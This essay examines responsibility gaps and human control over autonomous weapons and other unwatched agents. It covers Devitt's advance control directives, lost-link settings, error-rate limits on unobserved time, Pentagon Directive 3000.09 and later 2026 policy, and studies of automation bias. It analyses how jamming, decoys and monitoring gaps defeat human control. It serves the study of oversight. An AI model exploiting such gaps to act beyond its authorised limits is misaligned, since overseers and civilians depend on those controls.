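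Comparing the software to a soldier who drives a lorry out of radio range helps the captain's critics less, though it may seem a better comparison. If the soldier takes a footpath against orders, the captain may be innocent because the soldier is guilty. If software is driving, the captain has the same excuse, but there is no driver to blame. Sparrow thinks child soldiers present the same problem. In his view, they act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves, so nobody is responsible for the people they kill.

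Simpson and Müller disagree with Sparrow. They hold that Joseph Kony and the other leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving someone a task they are not competent to perform is negligent, as when a person hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. An army that sends out a poorly tested vehicle without a communications link is negligent in much the same way. This answers Sparrow well when the people in charge know, or ought to know, that the machine is not up to the job, but it does not cover a vehicle that passed every reasonable test.

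Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), points out that war already causes many harms that nobody answers for. He imagines a crewed and an uncrewed weapon under the same commander, both mistaking a school for a command post, and asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable in a person and unreasonable in a machine. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the machine's behaviour, he says, nobody is criminally liable for the first accident, as with human mistakes. That reasoning does not cover a commander who knows of the mistake and sends either weapon out again, though the law has its own tests for what a commander should have known.

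Jenks's comparison is useful because it stops people from expecting more of machines than of soldiers without saying why. But the first injury on a footpath can warn the captain only if someone reports it, and nine hours without communication make it easier to mistake the second and third for first accidents too.

### Was the error rate tolerable?

Simpson and Müller think the debate should be about risk. Every engineered system fails sometimes, so a society has to decide how reliable each kind must be, which they call its tolerance level. For a bridge, this might include a weight limit of five tonnes. If the bridge collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and strengthening it would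 have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame, and this kind of gap in blame is familiar and acceptable.

A single accident often cannot show whether a system is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug exceeds that rate, because that depends on how many other patients have them. Even if nobody deserves blame, the manufacturer may still owe that patient compensation, and the army may owe it to the woman with the broken leg.

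Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using robots in war. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. They also care about who bears the risk, and borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy seems wrong because it protects most people by endangering the rest. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, which leads to ten deaths and leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think robots could also reduce risk without leaving anyone worse off, since soldiers would be safe and civilians safer than before.

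A supply vehicle that prefers footpaths might injure fewer people in total than lorries do on the road, but it could increase the risk to people who may be walking on footpaths to keep away from lorries.

Silence does more damage to this defence than to tracing, because the defence depends on counting. Suppose lorries with drivers injure a villager once in 10,000 trips. If the vehicle were exactly as dangerous, the chance of 30,000 trips without an injury would be

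(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

So the army would need about 30,000 trips without an injury before it could be reasonably confident that the vehicle was safer. Forty vehicles, each making one trip a night, would take about two years to complete them. This assumes the army hears of every injury. If only a third of the victims complain, an apparent rate of one injury in 12,000 trips is really one in 4,000. A captain who appeals to a tolerable error rate has to know the rate, and that rate is uncertain when nobody observes the trips.

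Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show, because nobody yet knows how to set a fair standard of care for AI the way engineers do for bridges. They also worry that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions for similar reasons. The worry about engineers is a little unfair, since Simpson and Müller want public authorities to test and license the machines and would blame those authorities for failing to regulate. The objection about standards is right for now, at least for machines whose accidents nobody is counting.

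### Missing culprits and missing evidence

All these replies depend on someone being able to find out who knew what. We can separate that problem from the philosophical one by imagining a complete record of the nine hours and the months before them, including every conversation at the depot.

The record might show that the captain had read a report about vehicles on footpaths and sent this one out anyway. The captain is then to blame, whether or not anyone can prove it. If the real army has no copy of the report and the captain denies having seen it, there is an evidential gap, because a guilty captain can look the same as an innocent one. The killings in Zaporizhzhia are probably an example, and so is the Bakhmut test, if it went as described.

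Gaps in the evidence can suit the people they protect. If an officer switches off a recorder or tells subordinates not to report footpath incidents, responsibility can be traced to that choice as well.

The record might instead show many small failings. The company trained the software on few pictures of people at night. A test officer used an empty range, a procurement official accepted the results without asking about villages, and a staff officer drew the route from an old map. The captain was tired and did not check it. No single failing would have caused the injury, and each person could reasonably have expected someone else to catch the problem. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had it long before learning machines, which add people to the chain and make their contributions harder to separate.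 Several people are responsible here, though perhaps none of them enough to satisfy the woman's family.

A true gap could arise only in the remaining case, where the record shows that everyone took proper care, the trip was necessary and the risk was low. Even then, it is not obvious that any responsibility is missing. Blame may seem fitting only until people learn the facts, as when they find out that lightning caused the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) treats a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people actually bear and the amount that intuitively seems fitting. On that view, a gap can also be partial, as when a captain deserves only mild criticism for a very serious injury.

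### Different gaps, different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the argument over blame is too narrow. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the supply vehicle could produce all of them.

| Gap | In the case of the vehicle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a good excuse | Making sure someone in the chain understands the system's limits and can act on that knowledge |
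| Moral accountability | The captain cannot tell the family why the vehicle left the track | Users who understand how the system works and what their own part is |
| Public accountability | The ministry cannot explain the software to parliament because a contractor owns it | Officials who can answer for the system without relying on the contractor |
| Active responsibility | The engineers never thought it was their job to ask who uses footpaths | Training, time and motivation to prevent harm |

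This is partly why a single remedy often disappoints. Compensation would pay for the woman's treatment but would not give her an explanation. Software that explained its choices might satisfy an engineer months later, but the captain still could not have predicted the turn. Blame does not always require an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for the civilians it unlawfully kills. They are less sure about developers, who have less say over whether anyone uses the product.

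Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's broader remedy is meaningful human control. In their version, the person to whom an action is traced must also know that they may have to answer for it. This condition is worth having only if that person can also refuse. An army could meet it on paper by writing the captain's name on a form, but if the captain could not refuse the mission or ask for better tests, the form would only provide a scapegoat, a danger they both recognise.

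### Is there a gap at all?

Some critics reject the idea altogether. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument against them rests on an incoherent presupposition. A simpler reason for doubt, given in *The Start Button Problem*, is that today's AI is not an agent in the way living things are. If the vehicle has no goals of its own, no one else's choice comes between the captain and the injured woman. This objection works fairly well against Sparrow, whose argument requires machines that are more than tools and less than persons. But Matthias's argument requires only machines that people cannot predict, which already exist.

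At the other extreme, the fatalists, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call them, think the gap cannot be closed. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also puts Matthias in this group. The label is a little too strong. Matthias says that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge the gap, but he ends by asking for changes in moral practice and law. Sparrow thinks armies can avoid the problem by not deploying autonomous weapons. The fatalist case is strongest when a machine has to keep learning to be useful. A supply vehicle could probably do its job with the learning switched off before each trip, so somebody also decides whether to leave it on.

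The philosopher Peter Königs defends a middle position, that robots do create responsibility gaps but the gaps need not be a problem. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) replies that this makes no sense, because a gap that troubled no one would not be a gap. That seems right as a point about the word, but Königs's critics still have to show that people should be troubled when someone is hurt even though everyone took care.

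*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can take responsibility for harm done by AI just by saying so. If the captain visits the family and says "I answer for this", the family has someone to question and to hold to a promise of help. Whether this makes the captain responsible depends on an old dispute, to which Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps. Some philosophers think responsibility is a fact that we try to track when we praise and blame people. If so, the captain's words cannot create guilt that was not already there. Others think responsibility arises from these practices, so a custom that supply captains answer for their vehicles could make them responsible. Such a custom would also give captains a reason to be careful at 20:00.

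Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the responsibility gap incoherent and prefer to replace it with the control gap, which exists when the causal control that an agent exercises differs from the moral control that it ought to have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly replaces the idea with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Focusing on control is useful for unwatched machines because a lack of control can be found before anyone is hurt. If the army ought to have been able to stop its vehicle near a village, something was already wrong when the link failed at 21:00, even if the woman had stayed at home.

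## Can people authorise in advance what they will not be able to watch?

The captain who sent out the supply vehicle could decide whether it left but could not control where it went after 21:00. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons made "meaningful human control" a slogan in the 2010s. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines it by two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system tracks human reasons if it responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. Its actions can be traced if at least one of those people understands what it can do and knows that others may fairly blame them for its effects.

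Neither condition requires a radio link, and having a person in the loop does not guarantee that either is met. For example, a naval commander might send an uncrewed underwater vehicle to survey a strait for mines, where it will stay down for 72 hours and report when it surfaces. If the vehicle avoids divers and coral because its designers and commander care about them, its behaviour tracks their reasons. If the commander also knows how reliably it detects a diver, and expects to answer for any mistake, the tracing condition is met too, even though nobody is watching the vehicle.

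But the reasons for a mission can change while the vehicle is out of contact. Suppose that on the second evening the two sides sign a truce that closes the strait to naval vehicles. The commander now wants to recall the vehicle but cannot reach it. For the rest of the mission, it tracks reasons that its commander no longer has. Meaningful human control can therefore survive without live contact, but only while the reasons for the mission hold or if the machine can recognise that they have lapsed, and machines are much worse at recognising the end of a war than at detecting a low battery.

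*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) cites a stricter standard from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to step in and switch them off in time. That would rule out any weapon that its operators cannot contact. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, prefers meaningful command, which keeps someone responsible without requiring constant direct control.

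### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt starts from the difference in speed between machines and people. Interceptors and swarms act too fast for their overseers to keep up, while an underwater vehicle crossing a deep ocean does so little for so long that people stop paying attention. People cannot speed up careful moral reasoning to match the faster machines, so Devitt proposes that they do this reasoning beforehand.

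Devitt's military "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient sets out which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted a way to refuse tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. The military version is a kind of contract. People with authority choose in advance what an autonomous system may do, and they are responsible for what follows, even if it happens days later.

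Most of the work of authorisation comes before anyone signs. The commander first practises with the system in simulations that run at a human pace. Engineers slow down a fast system so that the commander can go through each decision. At a hundredth of normal speed, a decision that takes an interceptor a fifth of a second would last 20 seconds. They speed up a slow system so that the commander can follow its behaviour as a connected sequence of events. At 100 times normal speed, the 72-hour survey would take 43 minutes. For a swarm, engineers would run many fast simulations with different hazards and show the commander the range of results.

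The commander also has to learn the system's logic and halting conditions and become competent with probabilities. Devitt suggests that armed forces could test these skills and leaves each country to decide how much training is enough. The signatories then choose, with expert advice, which actions to permit. They also have to consider omissions. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat and could help only by giving away its position, so somebody should decide beforehand whether it stops.

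Devitt does not prescribe the limits for any particular deployment. For the survey of the strait, a useful directive would probably specify the area, depth and hours, the software version that engineers tested, and the sea conditions in which the tests apply. It would also cover encounters with divers, fishing nets and foreign warships, and record what each signatory was vouching for. An engineer might sign for the test results, an intelligence officer for the claim that nobody trawls there in June, and the commander for the decision to go. If the vehicle then tore a trawler's net, an inquiry could use the separate signatures to identify whose claim had been wrong, which it could not do with a single signature for the whole directive.

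Reports during a mission can also be paced so that people can follow them. Devitt suggests that a vehicle's log could compress the empty hours and highlight changes, such as a failed sensor or an encounter with another vessel. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat from the Australian company Ocius, works somewhat like this, with remote operators taking over when it needs to avoid a collision. This helps only when there is a communications link, so the submerged vehicle's operators learn what happened only afterwards.

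### Signing for other people

A patient who signs an advance care directive consents to what others may do to the patient's own body, but a commander who signs a control directive authorises what a machine may do to divers, fishing crews and enemy sailors, none of whom have consented. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders take the decision less seriously because they are not at risk themselves, and replies that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been part of something wrong. Those risks are a reason to expect commanders to take care, but the people affected still have not consented.

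So a control directive's legitimacy has to come from somewhere else, such as the commander's lawful authority and the care taken over people who had no say. A hospital's standing order, which lets nurses give certain drugs without calling a doctor, might be a closer comparison. Staff who write a standing order have to show that it is safe for patients they have never met.

An advance medical directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and had several serious conversations with doctors, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt applies the same test to command. A commander who received only the favourable test results did not really choose, and responsibility then shifts towards whoever withheld the rest.

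The evidence from medicine is also discouraging. Devitt cites a review by R. Sean Morrison, a palliative care specialist, on the wealth of evidence that advance care planning does not lead to better outcomes. Illness can develop in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can have a narrow set of functions and will not change its mind about the agreement. This is partly right, since a survey vehicle can do far fewer things than a dying body can. But this consistency is an advantage only if the directive foresaw the situation. When a patient's instructions do not fit, a relative or doctor at the bedside can ask what the patient would have wanted. When a vehicle is out of contact, no person can do the same for the commander's instructions, so interpreting them is left to the software they were supposed to restrain.

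This makes prohibitions the most dependable part of a control directive. Patients first used advance directives mainly to refuse treatment. A prohibition such as "never enter water shallower than 20 metres" still makes sense in circumstances that nobody predicted, while "investigate suspicious objects" may not.

### Limits that work without a link

Operating limits turn such prohibitions into rules a machine can follow. A limit on area is the most familiar, but a machine can keep to it only if it can determine its position. Satellite jamming often accompanies jamming of the operator's link, so a drone may lose contact with its overseers and the ability to locate itself at the same time. A time limit is more reliable because a clock needs no signal. The two limits work best together. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must land within 30 minutes cannot get more than 50 kilometres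 away, even if it is lost, unless the wind carries it farther.

Limits on target type depend on the recognition software they are meant to restrain. An order to attack only tanks offers little protection if the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Adding a limit on place helps, because that mistake is less likely to matter in a desert than among farms. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably looking only for propane tanks, but this narrow target type protected nobody because the tanks were at petrol stations.

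People also have to choose the lost-link behaviour, and no setting is safe everywhere.

| Lost-link behaviour | Where it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A parcel drone with a clear way home | The route crosses other traffic or leads an enemy to the launch site |
| Wait | An aircraft with fuel to spare above empty sea | The fuel runs out before contact returns |
| Shut down | A slow ground vehicle in a fenced yard | It stops on a level crossing, or software stops after paying half the suppliers |
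| Continue | A cargo ship in mid-ocean | The instructions were wrong, or the reasons for them have changed |

An enemy with a jammer can choose when this behaviour begins. If jamming sends every drone home, it is an easy defence, so armies under attack tend to prefer "continue". A port operator with no enemy can usually choose a more cautious setting, as long as it tells other traffic what the machine will do.

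An agent's authority can expire before it has to stop running. The survey vehicle may have power for five days but permission to survey for only three, because the intelligence about fishing boats is reliable for only that long. After that, it should do nothing except come home. Similarly, a software purchasing agent left running overnight at a warehouse might hold credentials that stop working at 06:00 unless a manager renews them, so it loses the ability to spend even if everyone forgets about it.

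Finally, people can reserve irreversible actions for themselves. The purchasing agent can compare suppliers and prepare an order for 40 tonnes of fuel, but must wait for a manager to place it. It can archive old files but not erase them. This causes delays, which commercial operators can often tolerate. The rule restricts weapons much more, because killing someone is irreversible and an agent out of contact cannot ask for approval. A commander could still approve an attack on a particular ship before losing contact with the weapon, but approving an attack on "any warship in this area" would leave the irreversible choice to the machine.

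### How long may an agent go unobserved?

A time limit needs a number, and probability can supply a rough one. Suppose an agent makes serious errors at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that one error does not make another more likely. Divide an interval of T hours into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without an error is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance of at least one serious error is therefore

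P = 1 − exp(−rT)

If the survey vehicle makes one serious error per 1,000 hours on average, r is 0.001, and for the 72-hour mission

P = 1 − exp(−0.072) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. If the commander wants to keep the chance below 1%, the interval can be at most

T = −ln(0.99) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 10 hours

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error could do. One per cent may be needlessly strict for a vehicle that might scrape a reef, but it is alarmingly high for one that might sink a ferry.

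If the vehicle surfaced every ten hours, somebody would learn of an error within ten hours and could stop the vehicle from repeating it. If it surfaced only at the end of the 72-hour survey, an error would be about 36 hours old on average by then. Surfacing more often would not make the vehicle more reliable, and the chance of an error over the 72 hours would still be about 7% if nobody intervened. Contact helps only if a person examines what the vehicle has done, so an automatic "all well" signal should not restart the ten-hour period.

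With more vehicles, the commander has to hear from them much more often. If 40 vehicles each have the same error rate, the chance that at least one makes a serious error in 72 hours is about 94%. To keep the chance of a serious error anywhere in the fleet between reports under 1%, the commander would have to hear from every vehicle every 15 minutes.

All this assumes that someone knows r. As with the supply vehicle's 30,000 trips, H hours of testing without a serious error give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/H. To keep the risk under 1%, the unobserved interval can be no longer than about H/300. Ten unobserved hours therefore require about 3,000 hours of testing without a serious error, or 125 days of continuous running. The tests must also resemble the mission. Three thousand hours in a clear, quiet bay show very little about how the system will perform in a muddy strait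 full of nets, and an update to the recognition software may put H back near zero.

The error rate is also not constant when an enemy is trying to raise it. Suppose that during 2 of the 72 hours someone uses decoys and false signals, and the error rate rises to 0.05 per hour. The expected number of errors is then 70 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.17, with more than half of that coming from those two hours, and the chance of at least one error is about 16%. The attacker also chooses which two hours, and a decoy that fools one vehicle will probably fool every other vehicle with the same software. Averaging the rate over the whole mission does little to help a commander with this, so it is safer to set the limit for the worst plausible hours, or to have the vehicle withdraw when its sensors start to give conflicting readings.

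### What the Pentagon's rules require

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on authorising autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not require a human in the loop, as War on the Rocks points out, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The word "appropriate" leaves much undefined. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the directive's wording with that of allies and offers draft procedures that a unit could use.

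The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons limited attacks only in time, while the 2023 version adds a geographic limit and leaves room for others. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original, so his reading deserves weight, but the directive sets no maximum duration or area. The limits have to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and a commander might intend a weapon to search half an ocean for a month. Scharre also notes that testing now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will keep within their limits, a softer standard than the earlier requirement to "ensure" that they did.

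The 2023 text contains surprisingly little about lost communications. The 2012 text explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if communications failed, from selecting targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 text has no such clause. It does require senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies, and this probably covers a drone that begins choosing its own targets when the link drops. But that rule governs who approves the design. A weapon that has passed review may keep attacking without contact while it is inside its area and has time remaining. It must break off or consult an operator when it cannot finish within its limits.

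Communications failure and jamming otherwise appear only in the glossary, among the possible causes of "failure". Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The glossary also defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even when it fails. On a strict reading, a weapon that nobody can stop during jamming is not operator-supervised and should lose the exemption from senior review for weapons that defend bases and ships, though the directive does not say so explicitly.

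It would matter because the 2023 revision also made such weapons more dependent on a network link. According to Scharre, the old exemption required people to be in the same place as a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The weapon can now defend a base from somewhere else, or protect an uncrewed ship, so nobody is close enough to do that if the network fails.

The directive partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar conditions. It requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Before fielding a weapon, the military must also have a way to monitor for such changes. It is doubtful how far this happens in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which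 audits federal agencies for Congress, of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, but without monitoring nobody can tell whether the error rate from testing still applies.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review and the checks that go with it. The waiver does not mention the paragraph containing the general policy on time and area, so the duty to set those limits remains even when senior officials do not check them. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers and make the reviews transparent.

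The directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber capabilities. It therefore does not apply to the army's supply vehicle, even though the vehicle could run somebody over.

### A new doctrine and an overdue directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate each action, and it looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous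 ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the chapter if the chapter describes only the future, but the planned move from human approval to human monitoring makes the communications link much more important. A system that needs approval for each attack can hold fire when it loses contact, but a monitored system keeps operating unless someone has programmed it to stop. Whoever authorises monitored systems must therefore also decide in advance what those systems may do when nobody can monitor them.

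On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". If that ability must be continuous, an agent fails the test whenever it is out of contact. If monitoring can wait until the agent returns, nearly any agent that comes back would pass. The updated directive could settle which is meant.

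The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable, without government approval, an AI system on which US forces depend, so a manufacturer's remote off switch cannot serve as an independent safeguard. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House's summary of the memorandum, presents accountability as a central pillar, but the duties under that heading concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, and add nothing for a foreign family whose relative has been killed by an autonomous weapon.

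CSIS wanted the Pentagon's update to define autonomous weapons in a way that covers software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement, likely causing friendly fire and harm to civilians in allied countries (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the new text would prevent such accidents.

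The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. As of early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the update, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, has changed. The update may be late, or it may exist unpublished, as the targeting doctrine did for about two months before Bloomberg reported on it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Meanwhile, the US military is preparing to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a planned command for the military's drones and robots should reach its first operating stage by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists include new career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, but no revised rules on autonomy. Had the Pentagon met its September deadline, the first yearly review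 of the new directive would be due about a month before the command is supposed to start work.

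## How well do people supervise when information is late, partial or spread over many machines?

The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which machines start actions while people monitor them. Psychologists have studied this kind of work for decades and found that people are not very good at it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules, and then made the program fail. Volunteers who had only monitored the program understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do than those who had done more of the task themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought passivity was the most likely cause. People who watch a program choose a route may not know the reasons for it, as they would if they had worked it out themselves.

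Endsley and David Kaber tested thirty people in a follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automation helped most when it carried out the actions, but only while it was working properly. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

Real supervisors may wait months for a failure, which probably makes them worse at spotting one. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1993 experiment in which people noticed few of the failures of a highly reliable system. A long run of safe trips is therefore good evidence that a machine is reliable, but it also makes the person supervising it less alert.

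An overseer whose link has just come back is worse off than Endsley's monitors, who could watch the screen throughout. After the supply vehicle's nine-hour silence, its operator has to find out where it is, what it has done and whether its sensors still work before giving it a sensible order, and the vehicle may be driving towards the next village in the meantime.

### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is well known enough to be named in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but experiments have produced conflicting results about how strong it is.

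In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark and had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Participants who changed their answers were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without being convinced.

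Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much less deference. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and then offered advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

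The two experiments differ in many ways, but what people could check the advice against matters especially for unwatched machines. In the easier aircraft rounds, people had a picture and a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of something they had seen for less than a second. An overseer reading a brief status report from a submerged vehicle is closer to their position.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets more discerning. That is plausible, and the cadets still differed from the public after adjusting for skill at the task. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the number of trials is about what one would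 expect if it includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft. Their experiment did not test the most important monitoring error, which is failing to act because no alarm has sounded.

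People are worse at checking automated advice when they are rushed. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions and could accept or reject the software's advice. They caught fewer of its mistakes when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

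Advice can also move the same person in different directions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, followed 62 cadets over three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. When the robot recommended putting civilians' safety first, most of the cadets it had swayed earlier changed their positions again, often back to where they had started. The robot's influence did not last, which is a little reassuring, but the result also suggests that whoever writes the last recommendation has considerable power.

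### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal did not get through, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

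The battery's crew had a live display, but it showed the software's conclusion that the target was a missile, so watching it could not tell them that the target was an aircraft. They needed a second source, such as a fuller picture of the air traffic from headquarters, but part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

On 2 April the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. This failure of supervision differed from the first in that the officer had the authority to hold fire but had lost track of what the machine would do next.

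The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system built for heavy missile attacks. The war in Iraq involved nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a warning even if they knew the software was 99.99% accurate with aircraft.

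### Steering and supervising through a delay

In the 1960s, William Ferrell had people move objects with a remote-controlled arm that responded up to about three seconds late. They soon stopped steering continuously and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made another. Much of the later research on delay also concerns steering, so there is less direct evidence about how delay affects someone who only supervises.

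Moving and waiting works if the machine can stop and the delay is short. With a 200-second round trip to a submerged vehicle 150 kilometres away, ten small corrections would take more than half an hour of waiting. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. When delays are long, people have to give the machine a goal, let it handle the details, and supervise it by judging old reports. They also have to work out what has probably happened since each report, and act on that guess before they can check it.

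A complete loss of contact is worse than a delay because the overseer does not know how long the loss will last. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and called a total failure of the data connection a critical concern. MARIN says a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as holding a safe position by itself.

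### How many machines can one person serve?

Robotics researchers estimate this from two times. The neglect time, N, is how long an operator can safely leave a machine alone. The interaction time, I, is how long each check takes. After checking one machine, the operator has N minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough to check N/I others. Adding the first machine gives

number of machines = N/I + 1

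If a machine can run alone for 10 minutes and each check takes 2 minutes, one operator can supervise at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 machines. Checking all six takes 12 minutes, by which time the first is due for another check, so the operator never gets a break. Several factors lower this limit.

Delay makes each check longer. If the operator has to wait one minute for a reply, a check takes 3 minutes and the number of machines one operator can supervise falls to four (10/3 + 1 ≈ 4.3).

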